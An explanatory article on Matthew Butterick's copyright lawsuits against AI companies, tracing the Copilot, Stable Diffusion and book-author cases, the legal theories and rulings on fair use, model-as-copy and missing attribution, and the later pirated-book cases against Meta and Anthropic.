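# Matthew Butterick's influence on AI copyright lawsuits and policy

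## Butterick and the lawsuits of 2022 and 2023

Matthew Butterick is an American typographer, programmer and lawyer. Between November 2022 and July 2023, he and Joseph Saveri, a class-action lawyer in San Francisco, filed lawsuits against GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Meta over generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Developers build this software by running an algorithm over an enormous collection of existing works, called training data, to produce a model of the statistical patterns in them. Programmers, artists and authors still hold the copyright to many of those works. In every suit, the plaintiffs complained that their work had been used without their permission.

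Many others have sued since. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, a running map of the US litigation, showed 139 suits at the end of August 2026. It is hard to say how many of them Butterick influenced, because plaintiffs with the same grievance, suing under the same statute, tend to write similar complaints.

### The Copilot post

Butterick designed typefaces after leaving Harvard, then founded a web design company, which he sold in 1999 to Red Hat, an open-source software firm. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Billion-Dollar Copyright Battle Starts With a Font Designer*, he was working at Red Hat while Microsoft campaigned against open source, arguing that software made from other people's code would be a jumble of intellectual property violations. He graduated from law school at UCLA in 2007, shortly before the recession made it hard for junior lawyers to find work,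 and became known instead for *Typography for Lawyers*, a website and later a book on laying out legal documents. By 2022 he had been away from legal practice for 12 years, by his own count, and his licence had lapsed.

In June 2022 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts programmers' code, began selling Copilot, which completes code as the programmer types. Its developers had trained it on public code, including Butterick's. He replied the same week with a blog post, *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*.

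The post relies on a fact that outsiders often miss, which is that open-source authors keep the copyright in their code. They give others permission to copy, change and redistribute it, on conditions set out in a licence. Under the MIT licence, which Butterick uses for his own software, anyone who passes the code on must include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is stricter, so a programmer cannot put GPL code into an MIT-licensed project, because that would pass on permissions the programmer never had.

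Butterick wrote that Copilot "completely severs the connection" between the licensed code that goes in and the code that comes out. Somebody who copies code from a public repository can read the licence and follow it, but a Copilot user receives a function with no author or licence attached. In its guidance, Microsoft told users to check for violations themselves but gave them none of the information they would need.

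Butterick also conceded that if training an AI system counts as fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, then the licence conditions do not apply to training, since a person who needs no permission need not meet its terms. This concession matters for everything he filed later. The output might still infringe. He expected regulators to demand proof of the link between inputs and outputs, and careful organisations to ban tools like Copilot. More than three years later, he acknowledged in an update to the post that the ban had not happened.

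Saveri, who liked typography, already followed Butterick's blog and had bought one of his fonts. After reading the post, he emailed Butterick to ask whether there might be a case in it, Bloomberg Law reports, and a series of phone calls followed. Butterick had reactivated his law licence by September 2022. In October he announced that the two were investigating Copilot, and in November they sued.

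### What a copyright owner can sue over

Copyright gives the author of a book, picture or program the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it (make "derivative works", in legal language), distribute it and display it publicly. Anyone else who does these things without permission infringes the copyright, unless an exception applies. Copyright covers the way an author expresses facts, but anyone may use the facts themselves.

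Fair use is the exception on which AI companies rely. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work, with imaginative writing getting more protection than factual writing
- how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was
- the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value

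No single factor decides fair use, and results depend heavily on the facts. AI companies prefer to cite the Google Books case. Google scanned millions of books without permission to build a searchable database that displayed only snippets, and a federal appeals court held that this was fair use because its purpose was "highly transformative". The companies say that training is similar because the model learns statistical relationships between words or pixels. Butterick told Bloomberg Law that, unlike the Google database, these models can compete directly with the people whose work trained them, which is mainly an argument about the fourth factor.

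A copyright owner can claim that an AI company infringed by copying works to train its model (an input claim) or that the model's output infringes (an output claim). Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, calls the input claim "the big kahuna". For an input claim, the owner has to show that the work was in the training data and then defeat fair use. For an output claim, the owner has to connect a particular picture or passage with a protected work, which is difficult when the two look nothing alike.

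Saveri and Butterick added a claim that the trained model is itself an infringing copy or adaptation of the works. They also brought claims under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This section forbids removing copyright management information, such as the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms, when the person removing it knows or should know that doing so will facilitate infringement.

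All of their suits were class actions, in which a few named people sue for everyone in the same position. They took this form mostly because the combined claims can justify the cost of suing a technology company when one person's claim would not. In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion* (2023), Butterick put the damage from that image generator at a nominal $1 per copied image, or about $5 billion in all. At that rate, Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist who found more than two hundred of her works in the training data, would be owed a little over $200.

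A class is only proposed until a judge certifies it. To do so, the judge must find, among other things, that the class is too large for its members to sue together by name, that their claims raise common questions, and that the named plaintiffs can fairly represent the rest. beSpacific's *AI Class Action Litigation Update (Books)* (2026), which reposts a survey by the nonprofit Authors Alliance, lists only one certified class among the book cases it covers, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to the survey, law firms drive these suits more than the named plaintiffs do. That fits Butterick's role, since he recruited the comedian Sarah Silverman, a friend from high school.

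### The cases in order

On 3 November 2022 two programmers filed *Doe v. GitHub* (2022) in the federal court in San Francisco, where all the later suits were also filed. They sued anonymously because Saveri and Butterick had reported death threats after announcing their investigation. The defendants were GitHub, Microsoft and six OpenAI entities. The proposed class included US copyright owners who had kept code in public GitHub repositories since 2015 under any of eleven licences, all of which require attribution, a copyright notice and a copy of the licence.

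The plaintiffs mainly claimed that the defendants had removed CMI in violation of the DMCA and breached the licences. They also alleged unfair competition, fraud, negligence and violation of California's privacy law, among other claims. Their initial claims did not include ordinary copyright infringement, though people usually call the case a copyright suit. This omission follows from Butterick's post, since open-source licences allow copying and the plaintiffs' grievance was about the broken conditions. Leaving out infringement also made fair use, a defence to infringement, less central to the case.

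A week later the lawyers filed a second, similar suit for two more programmers. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2022) describes an experiment with Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot. They typed the first line of a function to test whether a number is even. Codex completed the function and then added some test lines, the last of which gave the answer for minus one as "??". The question marks come from an exercise in *Eloquent JavaScript*, a textbook by Marijn Haverbeke, where they mark a blank for the student to fill in. This is good evidence that Codex had memorised the exercise, but much weaker evidence for the plaintiffs' wider claim that most of Copilot's output is nearly verbatim copying, because students had posted answers to this exercise on GitHub many times.

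In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023), filed on 13 January 2023, Andersen and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; Midjourney, which sells a rival generator; and DeviantArt, an online art community that had released its own generator. This time the lawyers pleaded copyright infringement, both direct (the company copies) and vicarious (the company controls and profits from infringement by others), as well as claims under the DMCA, the right of publicity and unfair competition law. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023) called the case the first copyright class action against makers of AI image generators.

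Its central idea was that Stable Diffusion is a "21st-century collage tool". In training, the software adds visual noise to an image step by step until nothing recognisable remains, and learns to reverse the process. Butterick reasoned that a system able to rebuild an image from noise is storing a compressed copy of it, much as a JPEG file does. He concluded that every output is therefore a derivative work, whether or not it resembles any particular original. He also warned that the generator could "flood the market" and do lasting damage to artists' sales. That October, Judge William Orrick largely granted Stability AI's motion to dismiss, with leave to amend, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

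The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad filed *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2023) on 28 June 2023. Their six counts were direct infringement, vicarious infringement, removal of copyright management information (CMI), unfair competition, negligence and unjust enrichment. They alleged that OpenAI had copied their books for training (the input claim), that the models were infringing derivative works (the model-as-copy claim), and that every output was one too (the output claim). On 7 July, Sarah Silverman and the authors Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey filed *Silverman v. OpenAI* (2023). The Fashion Law's *Sarah Silverman Among Authors Suing OpenAI & Meta for Copyright Infringement* (2023) described their suit as mirroring the earlier one.

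Tremblay and Awad had two kinds of evidence that OpenAI had used their books. First, ChatGPT could summarise the novels in detail, which they said was possible only if OpenAI had trained it on them. That claim is too strong, since a model could also learn a plot from reviews. Second, OpenAI had disclosed that 15% of the training data for GPT-3, an earlier model, came from two collections of books it called Books1 and Books2. From the sizes OpenAI gave, the lawyers estimated that Books2 held about 294,000 titles. They argued that only shadow libraries, which are websites such as Library Genesis (LibGen) that provide pirated books for download, had ever offered that many. They pleaded the link between Books2 and these sites as an inference.

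The lawyers had better evidence of the training data in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2023) than they had against OpenAI. The same three authors filed the case on the same day as the Silverman suit, and it concerned LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. Meta's paper on LLaMA listed a dataset called Books3 among its sources. EleutherAI, the research group that distributed Books3, had described it as derived from Bibliotik, a shadow library, and the person who assembled it put the total at 196,640 books. The lawyers searched the dataset and found many of their clients' titles. The counts were otherwise close to those against OpenAI. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the output theory within months, but the evidence about where the books came from remained useful for longer.

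### Later filings and the question of influence

Saveri and Butterick went on to bring more cases. Butterick now lists eight on his firm's website, counting the OpenAI suits as one. The four newer ones are *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, the Mosaic litigation (against Databricks), a case against Google over generative AI, and *Hendrix v. Apple*. Eight is a small share of the 139 on the map, even allowing for the map's broad scope, which includes shareholder suits and record companies' litigation against the shadow library Anna's Archive. Any influence Butterick had on the field would have come mostly through cases that other people brought.

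In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (2022), Butterick called the Copilot suit, "as far as we know", the first US class action over the training and output of AI systems. His website now goes further, saying he "invented" the first US cases challenging generative AI. The earlier, more modest claim is easier to defend. Thomson Reuters had sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 over material used to train a legal search tool, but that case was not a class action and did not concern generative AI. Getty Images sued Stability AI at the start of 2023 without Saveri and Butterick, as Fortune (2023) noted. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends open-source licensing, also objected to Copilot. It said in *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022) that it had been working on the problem for 18 months. Talks about its joining the suit as a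 plaintiff broke down.

To judge whether a later suit borrowed from Butterick's, it matters whether the two share a distinctive claim or piece of evidence, as well as which came first. A shared count of direct infringement is not evidence of borrowing, because any copyright lawyer would include one. A shared assertion that every output of a model infringes, or a shared estimate of the size of Books2, would be much stronger evidence. Publishers Weekly found the claims in later author suits "nearly identical" to those in the Tremblay and Silverman cases. That is a strong sign of borrowing, but lawyers often file overlapping class actions in the expectation that a court will combine them, so a matching complaint may be a bid for a place in the same case. The resemblance between the Tremblay and Silverman complaints is not evidence of influence, because the same lawyers wrote both.

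The most direct evidence of influence would be an acknowledgement from someone involved, such as a lawyer who credits the earlier complaint or a legislator who names the case as the reason for a bill. Such statements are rare, and lawyers have little reason to credit competitors, so the lack of an acknowledgement is weaker evidence against influence than an acknowledgement would be for it. The courts must decide separately whether the borrowed argument was correct.

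## Claims about outputs, models and missing attribution

The table compares three of the Saveri–Butterick complaints with three early suits that other lawyers brought, each as first filed.

| Case | Filed | Input claim | Output evidence | CMI claim | Class action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doe v. GitHub | 3 Nov 2022 | No infringement count | Answers to textbook exercises | Yes | Yes |
| Andersen v. Stability AI | 13 Jan 2023 | Yes | Images in the artists' styles, no close matches | Yes | Yes |
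| Getty Images v. Stability AI (US) | 3 Feb 2023 | Yes | Similar photographs, some with a garbled Getty watermark | Yes | No |
| Kadrey v. Meta | 7 July 2023 | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Concord v. Anthropic | 18 Oct 2023 | Yes | Near-verbatim song lyrics | Yes | No |
| New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI | 27 Dec 2023 | Yes | 100 near-verbatim passages from articles | Yes | No |

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, announced a suit against Stability AI in London on 17 January 2023, four days after the artists filed theirs, and sued in Delaware less than three weeks later. Its lawyers probably began work before they could have read the Andersen complaint. Unlike the artists, Getty had evidence that Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a smeared Getty watermark. This suggested that Stability AI had trained it on Getty's photographs, and it gave Getty a trademark claim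 as well. Getty later refiled the American case in San Francisco, where it accused Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs, and Judge Trina Thompson let most of the suit go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

The music publishers and the Times sued later, so their lawyers had time to study Butterick's complaints, and they built their cases differently. Concord and the other publishers typed requests into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and received lyrics almost word for word. One request was for a song about the death of Buddy Holly and named no existing song, but Claude answered with lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". The Times gave GPT-4 the openings of its articles and submitted 100 examples in which the model continued them nearly verbatim. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had contrived its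 prompts. That is a fair point about how often an ordinary user would see such output, but the model could hardly have continued the articles so closely unless it had memorised them.

Examples like these let a judge compare two passages side by side. The artists had no similar examples, and they conceded in their complaint that an output was unlikely to be "a close match" for any particular training image.

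All six complaints include a CMI claim, and Butterick's was the earliest. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because lawyers for photographers and publishers were already adding such claims to ordinary infringement suits. A likelier case of borrowing is the Times's allegation that OpenAI's models themselves infringe because they have memorised its articles. Butterick had claimed eleven months earlier that Stability AI's model was itself an infringing copy. However, the Times tied its version to passages the model could reproduce, and its lawyers could have reached the claim from that evidence alone. No lawyer in any of the three cases is known to have acknowledged Butterick.

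### Whether every output infringes

To prove that an output infringes, a copyright owner normally has to show that it is substantially similar to protected expression in the original. Butterick's collage theory treated every output as a derivative work, which would remove the need to compare individual outputs with the originals.

"Derivative work" has a narrower meaning in copyright law than in ordinary speech. The new work must carry over the original author's expression, as a translation or film adaptation does. A picture with none of an earlier picture's expression is therefore not derivative, even if it would not exist without the earlier one.

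Judge William Orrick was the first federal judge to rule on a challenge to claims of this kind, according to Ball, Lalla and colleagues in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward Following a First-of-Its Kind*. In October 2023 he let Sarah Andersen proceed with her claim that Stability AI copied her registered works in training, but dismissed most of the other claims with permission to amend. Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz lost their infringement claims because they had not registered their copyrights. He doubted that the claim about outputs could survive without allegations that they were similar to the artists' works. He also told the artists to explain what they meant by "compressed copies", since the complaint did not make clear whether the software contained the pictures or only what it had learned from them.

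Three weeks later, in Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta's request to dismiss every claim except the one that it had copied the books for training. The authors argued that since Meta had copied their books in full, they did not need to show that any output resembled them. Judge Chhabria held that they did need to show this, and noted that they had not described any output. In February 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the corresponding claim in the Tremblay and Silverman suits, also because the authors had not alleged similarity.

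Plaintiffs who identify specific outputs have done better. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who was by then hearing the authors' cases against OpenAI, refused to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of novels infringe copyright. The summaries in the Tremblay complaint were poor evidence of training, but summaries like them may be better evidence of similarity, because a long enough summary can copy an author's plot and characters. Two months later Judge Stein also let Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, pursue its output claim against OpenAI, as Barry Sookman (2025) reports.

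### Whether the model is a copy

Judge Chhabria also dismissed the model-as-copy claim against Meta, calling it "nonsensical" because he saw no way to understand LLaMA itself as a recasting or adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books. But a model might still be a copy in the simpler sense that a work is stored in it, just as a JPEG is a copy of a photograph even though it consists of numbers. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method and from which it can be perceived, with a machine if necessary.

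It matters, then, whether anyone can recover the work from the model. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on roughly two billion pictures, and the model takes up a few gigabytes, which is a byte or two per picture. A single uncompressed colour pixel takes three bytes. The model therefore cannot be storing all of its training images, so the collage description is wrong as a general account, though it is right about a small number of them. In January 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, generated 175 million pictures from them, and recovered about a hundred near-copies.

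The artists used research like this when they amended their complaint. They also quoted Stability AI's chief executive, who had boasted of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let their infringement claims proceed, a decision Barry Sookman (2024) calls important. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, he found two theories plausible: that the model is itself an infringing copy, and that distributing the model amounts to distributing the artists' works. Both theories depend on the works being inside the model in some form. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so Judge Orrick left the question of what the model contains for summary judgment, when he will look at the evidence.

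Judge Orrick has not yet ruled on the question. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) lists eight artists as plaintiffs, without McKernan, and adds the video-generation company Runway AI as a defendant. The judge has since moved the summary judgment hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, largely granting a request from Andersen, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. Courts in London and Munich have ruled on the question in the meantime.

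The High Court in London decided Getty's English case on 4 November 2025. Getty had dropped its input claim during the trial because it could not show that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the country. In Getty's view, a model is an infringing copy if making it involved unlawful copying, and Getty did not contend that the model still contained the photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but held that a model which has never stored or reproduced the photographs is not one. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

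A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court reasoned that the lyrics must be fixed in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because short requests reliably produced them. It concluded that the model was therefore a reproduction under German law. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover this kind of memorisation, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the output. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

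The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest, since GEMA proved that particular works came out of one model, while Getty did not try to prove that its photographs were still in the other. The most defensible position is that a model contains copies only of the works it can reproduce. Butterick was early to argue that a model can be an infringing copy, and the Munich court has accepted a version of that argument, but he applied it to everything in the training data. If the narrower view is right, each member of a class might have to show that the model had memorised their own work, which would make a class action much harder to run.

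### Section 1202(b) and the identicality rule

The Copilot suit did not depend on any of this, because its main claim was about missing attribution. Section 1202(b) forbids three things:

- intentionally removing or altering CMI
- distributing CMI while knowing that someone has removed or altered it without permission
- distributing works, or copies of them, while knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI without permission

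In each case the person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. An editor who cuts a photographer's name to save space removes CMI on purpose but does not necessarily break the law.

A CMI claim has practical advantages in a class action. Courts have generally not required the owner to register the work first, and few programmers register their code. The statute also sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so plaintiffs don't have to prove a loss. In their complaint, Saveri and Butterick assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one output that violated the statute in three ways, and calculated minimum damages of $9 billion on that basis.

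In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the other claims, including fraud, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. In a motion that HackerNoon reposted, the defendants pointed out that the complaint's examples of Copilot's output came from programming textbooks, not the plaintiffs' own code. The plaintiffs amended their complaint to add output that matched code they had written.

In January 2024 Judge Tigar held that a section 1202(b) claim requires an identical copy of the work with the CMI missing. According to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), he dismissed the programmers' claim because they had acknowledged that Copilot more often produces a modified version of existing code than a verbatim one. They amended it again, and he dismissed it for good in June. The ruling also hurt Butterick's second case, because Judge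 Orrick followed the same rule when he dismissed the artists' CMI claims that August.

Section 1202(b) does not contain the word "identical", but some judges require the copy to be identical to the original so that they can tell removal from omission. If two files are the same except that one has no copyright notice, somebody has probably removed the notice. The objection to this rule is that an infringer could escape liability by changing one variable name. District judges disagreed about whether to apply it, and in September 2024 Judge Tigar certified the question so the programmers could appeal before the rest of the case ended.

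### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On appeal, the programmers argued that section 1202(b) does not require an identical copy. In the *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), Saveri, Butterick and their colleagues said the programmers had alleged removal from existing works and were not asking for a general right to attribution. The defendants called the identicality rule a straw man and said the real issue was whether anyone had removed anything.

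Jesse Panuccio, an appellate lawyer who had joined the programmers' team, argued the case in February 2026. He told the judges that the defendants had stripped copyright management information from the code and then trained their programs "to ignore or remove" it, Courthouse News reported. Judge Eric Miller replied that the programmers would still have to show a realistic possibility that Copilot would reproduce their own code without attribution.

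Judge Miller (2026) ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September that the programmers had standing, meaning a real enough stake to sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. But he held that they had no claim under section 1202(b), because plaintiffs have to allege that someone removed or altered copyright management information (CMI) "from copies of existing protected works". On the programmers' own account, Copilot creates new works that never carried CMI, so it does not remove any.

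The programmers also claimed that the defendants removed CMI while preparing the training data. The court refused to consider this claim because the programmers had forfeited it, which generally means failing to raise an argument at the proper time. The forfeiture hurt their case, because an allegation that engineers deleted notices from downloaded files fits the court's reading of the statute much better than an allegation about output.

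Under the ruling, an engineer who deletes the copyright notice from a stored copy of an existing work has removed it, because the copy contained the notice. The copyright owner still has to prove that the engineer knew, or should have known, that the removal would help someone infringe. That may be hard if the copying was lawful. In June 2025, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the authors' remaining copyright management information (CMI) claim against Meta. He had found Meta's copying to be fair use, so there was no infringement for the removal to assist.

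Suppose Copilot produces a programmer's function word for word, without the notice. The programmer might have had a claim under Judge Tigar's rule, because the copy is identical, but the match is not enough under the Ninth Circuit's rule. John Lee of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, notes in an article on *Doe v. GitHub* that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. But the programmers had alleged "essentially verbatim" examples and lost anyway, so a plaintiff will need more than a close match.

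This is the least satisfying part of the decision. Copilot could generate a function from learned patterns, or it could retrieve a stored file and delete the notice at the top. Only the second clearly involves removal, but the user receives the same unlabelled function either way, and outsiders usually cannot tell which has happened. The distinction would also be harder to maintain if an American court agreed with the Munich court that a model contains the works it has memorised, because there would then be an existing copy in the model.

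If Copilot instead rewrites the function with new variable names and a different loop, the CMI claim fails under either rule unless there is other evidence of removal. The rewritten version may still infringe the copyright if it keeps enough of the programmer's expression, but the programmers had not pleaded infringement.

The plaintiffs have two breach-of-contract claims left, which are close to the grievance in Butterick's original post. However, contract law sets no $2,500 minimum for damages, and the loss from a missing credit on free software is hard to value in money.

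### News publishers and the right to be named

The Authors Guild and trade associations for book, news and scientific publishers filed a brief with the Ninth Circuit opposing the identicality rule. They argued that Congress had not written such a rule and that it would let a company escape liability by making small changes to what it copied. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took the other side with the nonprofit Public Knowledge. EFF (2025) warned that the programmers' reading would create "a freestanding right of attribution", with liability even for people who had infringed no copyright. US copyright law gives a right to be named only to some visual artists, and only for certain works. Mullin (2026) welcomed the court's decision on EFF's behalf in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*.

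EFF has the better argument about the statute, since "remove" is an odd word for never including something. The publishers have a point about incentives, because a company that strips credits during training and a company whose model merely fails to learn them can sell the same product. As a compromise, Bersh (2026), in a *Stanford Law Review* note, proposed making companies liable only for output that exactly matches the training data, where removal is clear and engineers could have prevented it. That would have helped the programmer whose function was reproduced word for word, so in this respect the Ninth Circuit's rule is harder on plaintiffs than the identicality rule it replaced.

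The decision makes the input version of the claim more important for news publishers. Raw Story and The Intercept, two online news organisations, had alleged that OpenAI extracted the text of their articles with software that left out bylines and copyright notices. If they can prove this, they can show removal from existing copies. Their cases are in New York, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions are not binding. Judge Stein allowed Ziff Davis's CMI-removal claim to go forward there in December 2025, but Judge Colleen McMahon had dismissed Raw Story's claim in 2024 for lack of standing. The Second Circuit scheduled argument on Raw Story's appeal for March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Judge Miller's opinion may help Raw Story because he accepted a substantial risk of future copying as enough for standing.

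The music publishers are more exposed, because their case against Anthropic is now in California, where the decision is binding. They had asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed 499 lyrics, both in training and in Claude's output. Anthropic wanted their CMI claim thrown out. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) records that, one day after the Ninth Circuit ruled, Anthropic filed a notice telling Judge Lee that the decision supported its position. The notice is documentary evidence that Butterick's first lawsuit influenced a later one, though the AI company was the side that used it.

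## Pirated books, fair use and Bartz v. Anthropic

When Saveri and Butterick sued OpenAI and Meta in 2023, they drew attention to where the companies had obtained the books used to train their models. Judges soon dismissed much of the rest of those complaints. A claim about pirated books later cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, but other lawyers brought that case.

### From Books3 to LibGen

In the Tremblay complaint, the lawyers guessed from the size of OpenAI's Books2 dataset that it was linked to shadow libraries. The guess was good, since Books1 and Books2 contained books from LibGen, and by late 2025 the authors and OpenAI were fighting over why the company had deleted both datasets. In Kadrey, the lawyers could point to Meta's own paper, which named Books3. In both complaints, they used the source of the books to show that the companies had copied them for training, but did not treat the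 downloading as a separate wrong.

Discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, showed that Meta's use of pirated books extended well beyond Books3. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), which summarises a later ruling, Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022. It decided to train on the collection in spring 2023, after employees had taken the question of licensing to Mark Zuckerberg. It downloaded another shadow library, Anna's Archive, in early 2024, months after the authors sued. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* quotes one employee who had described LibGen as "essential to meet SOTA numbers", meaning state-of-the-art test scores.

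Meta obtained these collections through BitTorrent, whose users download pieces of a file from one another and often upload pieces at the same time, which is called seeding. The uploading matters because it distributes books to strangers, which training a model doesn't require. In January 2025 Judge Chhabria let the authors add claims tied to the torrenting and ordered Meta to provide a witness on seeding, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta* (2026).

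In October 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who approved certain shadow-library downloads, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports. He also told Meta to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted on or about 13 July 2023, six days after the Kadrey authors sued.

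### Who brought Bartz

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024. Two other firms, Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein and Susman Godfrey, led the case. Their first complaint relied on Books3, which Anthropic had obtained as part of a larger dataset called the Pile. Discovery then revealed copying on a much larger scale. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, mostly from LibGen and a similar site called Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). When Judge William Alsup certified a class in July 2025, he limited it to those two collections and left out Books3, so the evidence that produced the settlement was found by the Bartz lawyers themselves.

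The two firms representing the Bartz plaintiffs have not publicly acknowledged a debt to Butterick. In *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), Lieff Cabraser credits no earlier suit and says its own case first made Anthropic's use of the two sites public. That case did start from Books3, the dataset at the centre of Kadrey a year earlier. But the Pile's creators had described Books3 in print, and in 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner published a searchable list of its authors in *The Atlantic*. Both firms had also been suing OpenAI over books since 2023. Kadrey probably helped make Books3 an obvious thing to look for, but a competent copyright lawyer could have found it without Butterick.

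### Butterick's argument against fair use

AI companies say that their models learn from books much as a person does, and Butterick replies that a person can learn without copying millions of them. In *Will AI obliterate the rule of law*, he cites the law professor James Grimmelmann's point that if the law exempts machine reading, a researcher can process a million books for free while someone who reads a few of them closely has to pay. The analogy with human learning is therefore loose, but this does not show that copying on such a scale is unlawful, because Google also copied millions of books and won in court.

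He also complains that the companies change their account of the technology. He says they claim the model "learns like a human" when defending training, but call it a "black box" when it does something nasty. The two descriptions are compatible, since a system can learn from examples in a way its makers cannot fully explain, though the shift may still be a good reason to distrust the companies. The complaint is hard to connect with any of the four statutory fair use factors.

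The strongest part of the argument is that the models, unlike Google Books, compete with the authors. In an interview quoted in Pixel Envy's *Matthew Butterick and A.I.’s Human Resistance*, Butterick said that Google's service told readers where to find the original, while generative AI does not. Charlesworth (2025) draws a related distinction in a law review article, arguing that the copier in the earlier technology cases was not trying to profit from the authors' expression, while a generative model uses expression to make more of it.

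There is some tension in Butterick's position. In his essay he says that artists can tolerate competition, and that he objects to AI companies breaking the law. But whether they broke the law depends on fair use, and his best argument against fair use is that the models compete with artists.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who was defending Meta and Stability AI, told Bloomberg Law in 2023 that he thought the companies would ultimately win on fair use. He and Bryan Casey had already made a version of the companies' case in their article *Fair Learning*, arguing that nobody owns the facts and ideas in a book, so a machine should usually be free to copy the book to learn them. Lemley stopped representing Meta in January 2025 because of its political direction, though he still believed it should win, according to Best of AI's *‘Neo-Nazi Madness’* (2025). By that August he was among the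 lawyers on Anthropic's *Reply ISO Motion Permitting Interlocutory Appeal* (2025) in Bartz.

Pamela Samuelson's reply is more about evidence than doctrine. She told Bloomberg Law that creators should not be so quick to demonise a new technology, and that "maybe some of this 'doom, doom, doom'" would not come about. She pointed out that streaming had opened up the music business and that some artists were already using AI tools. A prediction that models will ruin the market for books is not proof that they have done so, and the authors suing Meta would have trouble proving that harm.

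### Two rulings in one week

Judge Alsup ruled first, on 23 June 2025. As Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) explains, he divided Anthropic's conduct into three uses and analysed each separately:

- training language models on the authors' books was fair use
- scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, to replace them with digital copies, was fair use
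- downloading pirated books to build a permanent central library was not fair use, at least on the evidence then before him

Judge William Alsup rejected the argument about competition. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to a flood of competing books. He reasoned that copyright protects authors from copying, not from other people's original work.

The pirated library was different because Anthropic had kept books it might never use for training. Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) quotes Judge Alsup's broader statement that such piracy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company used the copies for training immediately and then discarded them. That statement would cover almost any AI company that downloaded from LibGen. It also went beyond the facts of the case, since Anthropic had not discarded its copies.

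Two days later, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey. He analysed the downloading and the training together, because Meta's downloads all "had the ultimate purpose of LLM training". He found that the training was fair use, and therefore that the downloading was too. He did not yet rule on the claim that Meta had uploaded books to other BitTorrent users.

On competition, though, his view was much closer to Butterick's. He considered Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren poor because a person learning to write cannot produce endless competing books at almost no cost. In his view, market dilution, the theory that a flood of AI-made works harms the market for human ones, could defeat fair use even if no output copied anything. He expected it to harm unknown novelists trying to get noticed more than famous ones. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal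 in many circumstances.

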